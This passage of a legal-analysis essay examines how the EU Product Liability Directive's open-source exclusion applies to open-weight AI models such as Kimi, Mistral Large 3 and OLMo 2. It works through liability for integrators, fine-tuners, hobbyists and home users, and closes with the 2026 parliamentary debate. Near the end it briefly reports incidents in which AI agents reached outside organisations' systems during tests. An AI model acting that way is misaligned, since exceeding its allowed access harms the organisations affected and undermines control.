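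### A free release and a paid API

Most cases will depend on whether a model's release is commercial. A non-commercial release is not on the market, so it would fall outside the directive even without the exclusion. The directive applies to a commercial release even if the model is fully open. Openness still matters for the burden of proof and for recital 14's lenient treatment of public repositories.

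Companies that publish weights usually sell something related to them, most commonly an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the company's computers and pay for each one. Free weights attract developers, some of whom later choose to pay for the API or a cloud contract. Developers who never pay may still write tools for the model or report its faults. A good free model also makes it harder for competitors to charge for theirs.

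Moonshot's releases follow this pattern. It offered Kimi K3 only on its own platform from 16 July 2026 and released the weights later that month, according to Interconnected. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the paid API on 23 October at $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $10 per million of output, and that Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on schedule, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covered the release the next day. Because the free weights were part of a paid product's launch, the broad reading of commercial activity clearly covers them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly concludes that the directive applies in full when a company distributes an open-weight model "as part of a commercial offering". That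 phrase does not specify how closely the free model and the paid product must be connected.

Companies will answer that, under recital 14, uploading to an open repository is not in itself commercial. People who download the weights pay nothing and don't have to provide any data, and the company may never learn what they do with the model.

This answer works well for a carmaker whose research laboratory publishes a model for reading medieval handwriting, but badly for a company that sells access to a model it also gives away. Both companies would be exempt on the narrow reading.

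The AI Act also has a test for this in recital 103, under which the exceptions for open-source AI do not cover components that the provider monetises, whether through a price, personal data, or technical support and other related services. Posting a model on an open repository is not in itself monetisation, as Chun and colleagues also note. A paid API for the same model looks like a related service, so a claimant could cite recital 103 as evidence of what the legislators regard as doing business with AI. The developer could reasonably reply that recital 14 of the directive repeats the price and the personal data but not the services, and that the omission may be deliberate.

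The dispute concerns only the downloaded copies. If Moonshot's paid API injures someone, the exclusion offers no protection, because the company charges for it.

### Four releases

The releases below show how the conditions combine. All predate 9 December 2026, so the new directive does not cover these versions, but they are test cases for later models released on similar terms.

| Release | Licence | Free and open-source? | Commercial? | Excluded? |
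|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, if on Kimi K3's terms | Moonshot's own, with limits on large hosting companies | Probably not | Probably | Very probably not |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0, without training data | Uncertain | Probably | Probably not |
| OLMo 2, from a non-profit | Apache 2.0, with training data and code | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| A hobbyist's fine-tuned OLMo 2 | Apache 2.0 | Yes, if the hobbyist shares any new code and data | No | Very probably |

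Kimi fails to qualify for the exemption on two separate grounds. Moonshot AI's own licence for Kimi K3 requires a business that gives customers access to language models to have a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Such a licence does not give "anyone" the freedom to use the software. Willison (2026) observes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot consistently describes K3 as "open weight" and not "open source", and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the newer model as "open weight". To be exempt, Moonshot would need both a freer licence for K3.1 Pro and a court that adopted the narrow reading.

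Mistral Large 3 is a closer case. The French company Mistral AI released it in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The company's *Mistral 3* announcement presents the model as a foundation for businesses and developers to customise further. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records that the weights are public but that Mistral has given no information about the training data. The model is therefore open-source only if weights can serve as source code. Even then, the broad reading would probably cover the release because Mistral sells access to its models. A court that preferred the narrow reading could exempt it, so this prediction is less certain than the one for Kimi.

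Mistral's licences also vary by model. The company released Mistral Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence in April 2026, and its *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) page now directs users to Mistral Large 4. Anyone relying on the exclusion has to read the specific model's licence.

OLMo 2 has the strongest claim to the exemption of the three developers' models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published its weights, training data and code, which meets even the strict view of source code. Recital 14 also presumes that non-profits supply free software outside a business context. The institute could lose this protection if it sold access to the model or gave it away to support a paid service.

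BLOOM is a non-commercial model, but its licence bans certain uses, which probably puts it outside the exemption in Article 2(2). Its developers could still escape liability by proving that they supplied it non-commercially and so never placed it on the market.

The hobbyist is the safest of the four, whatever the base model. The licence tag on a fine-tuned model deserves some suspicion, though. The model card for k-l-lambda's *Kimi-K2.5-Eagle3*, a model on Hugging Face for use with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, contains only the tag "license: mit". A tag like this can't remove restrictions that came with someone else's weights. Kimi K3's licence, for example, extends its limits on hosting companies to derivative works, so the same limits apply to a fine-tuned K3. This changes little for a hobbyist with no business, because the model is not on the market anyway, but a hobbyist who rents out access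 to the model for €5 a month is a commercial supplier under any licence.

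## Integrators, modifiers and users: who is liable when the developer is not

Suppose a volunteer group publishes an open-weight model that reads photographs of gauges and displays. The group releases the weights, code and training data under a free licence and asks for nothing in return, so the exclusion protects it. The model sometimes misplaces the decimal point. Who has to pay for an injury depends on what happens to the model after somebody downloads it. The outcomes in the four cases below are legal analysis, and they assume that the model is software and that the misreading makes it defective.

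### A company builds the model into a health app

A company sells an app for people with diabetes. The user photographs a glucose meter, a model reads the number, and the app sets the dose on a connected insulin pump. One day the meter shows 2.1, which is dangerously low, but the model reads it as 21, which is very high. As a result, the pump delivers insulin when the patient needs sugar.

Under recital 15, the company is liable for the injury as an integrator, a manufacturer that builds someone else's software into its own product. The patient can't hold the volunteers liable, because they never placed the model on the market. The company can't escape liability by proving that it didn't write the model. It would have a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but testing the model on a few thousand photographs would have revealed it.

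The company is liable only for components that it integrates or consents to. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making it possible for users to connect a model of their choice or by recommending certain brands. If the patient had downloaded the volunteers' model and connected it herself, she would have to show that the app itself was defective, perhaps because it acted on any number it received. Her claim over the model's own error would be against the model's maker, whom the exclusion protects. A company can't avoid liability by advertising the model as part of the app and leaving the download to the user. In a similar example in recital 50, the manufacturer of a smart television remains liable for a video app marketed this way.

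If a business had supplied the model commercially, the patient could sue both companies. Article 8(1)(b) makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the product, and their liability is joint and several, so she could collect the full amount from either. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) gives the example of a car whose AI component makes it hit someone. The AI developer would be liable with the carmaker unless the model was non-commercial open-source software. According to Wagner, the component's maker must also have agreed to the integration. A licence that lets anyone build the model into a product probably satisfies this condition.

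The two companies then have to divide the loss. If the app company pays the patient €300,000, Article 14 lets it seek recourse, meaning repayment of all or part of that sum, from the model's developer. National law determines the share. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the app's design caused the defect, for instance because the app shrank the photographs until the decimal point vanished. If the model came from the volunteers, the app company has no recourse against them under the directive, because Article 14 covers only operators that are themselves liable. The app company then bears the whole €300,000.

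Under Article 12(2), micro and small software companies can also ask integrators to waive recourse in advance. Bertuzzi reports that large AI companies might put the same waiver into their licences. Whether that would work is unclear and probably depends on national contract law, because Article 12(2) does not mention large companies and Article 15 prohibits only limits on liability towards the injured person.

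### A firm fine-tunes the model and sells it

Another firm fine-tunes the volunteers' model to read the marks on medicine syringes and sells it to people who care for sick relatives. The decimal error remains after fine-tuning, and a patient receives ten times the correct dose.

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial under Article 4(18). If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

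Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a firm whose changes to an AI model make it a new provider under the AI Act is also a new manufacturer under the directive. Under their proposed test, a modification is substantial if it uses at least a third of the computing power that went into training the original model, or if "consequence scanning" (an assessment of what could go wrong) reveals a major increase in risk. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act, suggested the one-third threshold.

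Few firms that fine-tune a large model will use a third of the computing power it took to train the original, so whether a modification is substantial will usually depend on its consequences. Hacker and Holweg consider brief fine-tuning on harmless data insubstantial as a rule. Fine-tuning on biased or risky data is substantial even if the dataset is small, because a little training can make a model much more harmful. Training on people's ratings of the model's answers is usually substantial too. Giving the model new standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents usually isn't.

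The link to the AI Act is the weak point. The Act defines substantial modification for AI systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend the definition to models by analogy. A court could reject that analogy and apply the directive's own two conditions, but this raises a problem because volunteers may never have written a risk assessment. Wagner reads the term more broadly and would treat any change that affects the safety of at least part of the product as substantial. The syringe reader probably involves a substantial modification on every approach, because the firm gave a general model a medical use with new dangers.

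A modifier has a defence under Article 11(1)(g) if it proves that the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. A mechanic who changed a car's engine may be able to show that the brakes were left alone, but this is harder to show for a neural network, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model. Hacker and Holweg would instead test the original and the modified model for the same harmful output. If only the modified model produces it at a statistically significant rate, the modifier alone would be liable. If the original produces it too, the original developer would be liable, and both would be liable if both contributed.

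This creates a problem when the exclusion protects the original developer. The comparison shows that the decimal error was already in the volunteers' model, but the patient can't sue the volunteers under the directive. If the firm could also use the modifier's defence, the patient would have no strict liability claim even though a company sold the model.

Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification as a change to a product "after it has been placed on the market or put into service", and the volunteers' free release did neither. The firm was therefore the first to market the model, so it is liable as an ordinary manufacturer and can't use a defence reserved for modifiers. Recital 15 prescribes the same result for integrators. The argument is weaker if another company had already marketed the same model. Even then, a firm that sells the model under its own name counts as a manufacturer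 under Article 4(10)(b), however little it changed.

### A hobbyist fine-tunes the model and republishes it

A hobbyist who fine-tunes the model and gives away the result isn't liable under Article 8(2), because that provision covers only modifiers who supply or use the product commercially. Wagner illustrates this with a man who turns a pickup truck into a sports car in his free time and then sells it. The buyer can sue him only under national law, whereas a professional car tuner is liable under the directive. A company that later builds the hobbyist's version into a product is liable as an integrator.

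Liability is harder to assign when a hobbyist modifies a company's commercial open-weight model. The company remains liable for defects that were in its release, and under Article 13(1) its liability isn't reduced if the hobbyist made matters worse. If the hobbyist introduced the defect, the company would argue that the defect arose after the release.

A claimant can counter this defence, because a manufacturer loses it if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control. Under Article 4(5), control includes third-party modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. Read literally, the provision would make a company that publishes weights under such a licence liable for defects caused by anyone's substantial modifications.

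A court will probably require consent to a particular modification. Wagner describes the principle behind the directive as "liability follows control", and a company has no practical control over a model on a stranger's computer. Recital 18 supports this reading for components, since failing to prohibit a connection is not consent. But a licence that expressly permits modification goes further than failing to prohibit it, so companies can't be sure of winning this argument.

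### A private person runs the model at home

A man points a webcam at the display of an old boiler and lets the volunteers' model regulate the temperature. The display shows 65.0, but the model reads 6.5, so the boiler keeps heating. A neighbour who has come for dinner scalds her hands at the kitchen tap.

She may have no strict liability claim against anyone. The open-source exclusion protects the volunteers. The boiler's maker did not agree to the connection, and the boiler itself was not defective. Her host might count as a manufacturer if he wrote the program that links the camera to the boiler, because Article 4(10)(c) includes people who develop products for their own use. But he has a defence under Article 11(1)(a), because he neither marketed the program nor used it commercially.

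The directive doesn't make people liable merely for using a product. According to Wagner, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of AI systems in 2020, but the Commission chose to reform manufacturers' liability instead. The neighbour must therefore prove fault unless a national rule lets her claim without it. If her host had used a company's commercially released model, she could have sued that company under the directive.

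### Importers and hosting platforms

When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, Article 8(1)(c) also makes the importer and any authorised representative in the EU liable. If there is neither, liability extends to a fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and dispatches the goods. These rules suit physical goods better than downloads. A European company that commercially supplies an American or Chinese model may be its importer, but if users download the weights directly from abroad, there may be no importer.

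A distributor is liable only if the injured person asks it to identify a responsible operator in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. The same rule covers online marketplaces that lead an average consumer to believe that they, or a trader under their control, are providing the product. A site like Hugging Face, which offers free downloads under the uploader's name, will rarely meet that condition. If a model is never supplied commercially, no one is liable to the victim under these rules.

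### What remains for the injured person

Article 2(4)(b) preserves claims under national law for breach of contract and for fault, meaning negligence or intent. The user of the health app can rely on her contract with the app company. The scalded neighbour has no contract to rely on, so she must prove that somebody was careless. She has a good case against her host, who let an experimental model control a boiler that had no mechanical cut-off.

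Her case against the volunteers is much harder. She has to prove what careful volunteers would have done, that these ones didn't do it, and that the failure caused her burns, all without the directive's presumptions. Hacker and Holweg expect national courts to ask what each party could reasonably have done, given its control over the system, and to look to the AI Act for standards of care. They cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it knew about them. By analogy, the volunteers run a greater risk of liability if they receive reports of the decimal error and leave the model online without a warning than if they never hear of it.

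Under Article 8(5), member states may also compensate victims through existing or new national schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody can be held liable under the directive or the liable parties are insolvent. A state could probably cover victims of excluded software, because recital 11 leaves states free to run compensation schemes outside liability law.

The Commission had planned to make fault claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a breach of duty caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal "potentially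 hasty" and say it leaves a significant gap in enforcement. Wagner, writing before the withdrawal, saw no urgent case for the proposal. The proposal would have made the neighbour's claim against the volunteers easier, but she would still have had to prove fault.

### The case for and against the exclusion

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties welcomed the exclusion when negotiators agreed on the directive in December 2023. Shrishak (2023), writing for the council in *Product Liability Directive*, said that free software could continue to flourish and that developers could contribute without worrying about liability. This argument is strongest for small contributors, who earn nothing from their code. However, he called the directive as a whole a lost opportunity because victims still had to prove the defect.

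The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, took the opposite view of open-source AI. In November 2023 it argued in *FLI AI Liability Directive* (Fernandez, 2023) that the AI Liability Directive should cover non-commercial open-source systems as well as commercial ones. Its longer paper, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023), called the planned exclusion in the Product Liability Directive a worrying precedent.

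One of her reasons was that "open source" has no clear meaning for AI, so companies could use the label to escape liability and gain an advantage over competitors. The final wording of the exclusion partly addresses this, because open-source software must also be developed or supplied outside commercial activity to qualify. She considers Meta's Llama 2, her own example of a misleading label, to be commercial. But on the narrow reading of commercial activity, companies could still give away powerful models under free licences and stay exempt.

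Her argument about control is more specific to AI. A developer can't recall published weights, and anyone who has them can strip out the safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off an abusive user or repair a fault for everyone at once. So the incentive to be careful with open models has to work before release. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that volunteers would be paying for uses they can't prevent, and many would stop publishing. Fernandez was willing to consider a narrow exemption for academic researchers, but only if they kept the model from third parties and accepted security controls and outside audits. Researchers who met those terms would no longer be publishing open models, so the compromise doesn't resolve the disagreement.

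Another defence of the exclusion is that integrators are better placed to test, insure and pay. The app company knows that its model will control an insulin pump, can test it on glucose meters, and could have made the app ask for a second photograph before acting on a reading of 21. It can also buy insurance and add the cost to its price, whereas volunteers who charge nothing cannot recover the cost that way. Wagner traces this reasoning to American judges of the mid-twentieth century, who saw product liability as a way to spread losses among all customers.

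Kai Zenner, who advises a centre-right member of the European Parliament, disputes the premise in an article for the think tank CEPA. He argues that AI developers are usually best placed to manage the overall risk, and that American and Chinese companies use contracts to shift that risk onto small European firms. Fernandez had found evidence of such contracts. All five large developers whose terms she examined offered their services "as is", and four limited their liability to $200 or less, or to what the user had paid.

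This is a good objection to making integrators bear all the risk of commercial models. It is weaker against the exclusion, which doesn't protect companies that sell their models and impose such terms. An integrator that finds a volunteer model too risky can also choose another. A better objection is that the neighbour's accident involved no integrator. The argument that somebody else will test, insure and pay justifies the exclusion when a company sells the finished product, but not when people use the model directly.

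### Very large harms

Fernandez also warned that non-commercial models carry "even catastrophic risks" of misuse. Removing the exclusion would probably do little about these risks. The directive doesn't cover purely economic losses, which would make up much of the cost of a cyberattack on a payment system, for example. Claimants would also have to show that the potential for criminal misuse made a model defective.

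Even where the damage is covered, the developer may be unable to pay. If a model contributed to 1,000 deaths and each family had a claim for €500,000, the total would be €500 million. A volunteer with €50,000 in savings could pay each family €50. Liability beyond what a person owns also adds little deterrence, because that person would lose everything whether the damages were €1 million or €500 million.

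By contrast, a rich foundation or well-funded research institute could pay substantial damages, so liability would give it reason to test more carefully. Training a highly capable model from scratch is expensive, so these organisations are more likely than hobbyists to build one. If legislators wanted to narrow the exclusion because of large harms, limiting it to individuals and small groups would achieve most of the benefit of removing it. Compulsory insurance could increase the money available for damages, but the directive doesn't require it. For harms that no developer could pay for, safety requirements before release matter more than liability afterwards. Fernandez wanted both.

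### The October 2026 debate and the Commission's evaluation

The European Parliament discussed AI liability again on 22 October 2026, during a debate in Strasbourg on global AI governance. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules and that calls for more came from "a completely different planet".

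Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the Commission's decision, saying that it had supported the proposal but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the subject had gained new urgency after recent incidents in which AI agents reportedly reached outside organisations' systems during tests. The Product Liability Directive is poorly suited to such incidents, with or without the exclusion, because a model under test may not yet be on the market and a company whose systems it enters can't claim under the directive. Van Sparrentak's proposal would address the first gap. Her target was "big AI companies", and a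 law aimed at them could leave the exclusion for volunteers unchanged.

The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030 and every five years after that, and the first evaluation is the next scheduled occasion to reconsider the exclusion. Article 20 requires the Commission to report on the costs and benefits of the national laws, how the EU compares with other OECD countries (mostly wealthy democracies), and whether product liability insurance is available, but it doesn't mention open-source software. The Commission must also keep a public database of appeal and supreme court judgments under the directive. This will be a poor guide to how many people the exclusion leaves without compensation, because someone whose lawyer advises that the directive doesn't apply will probably sue under national law or not at all.
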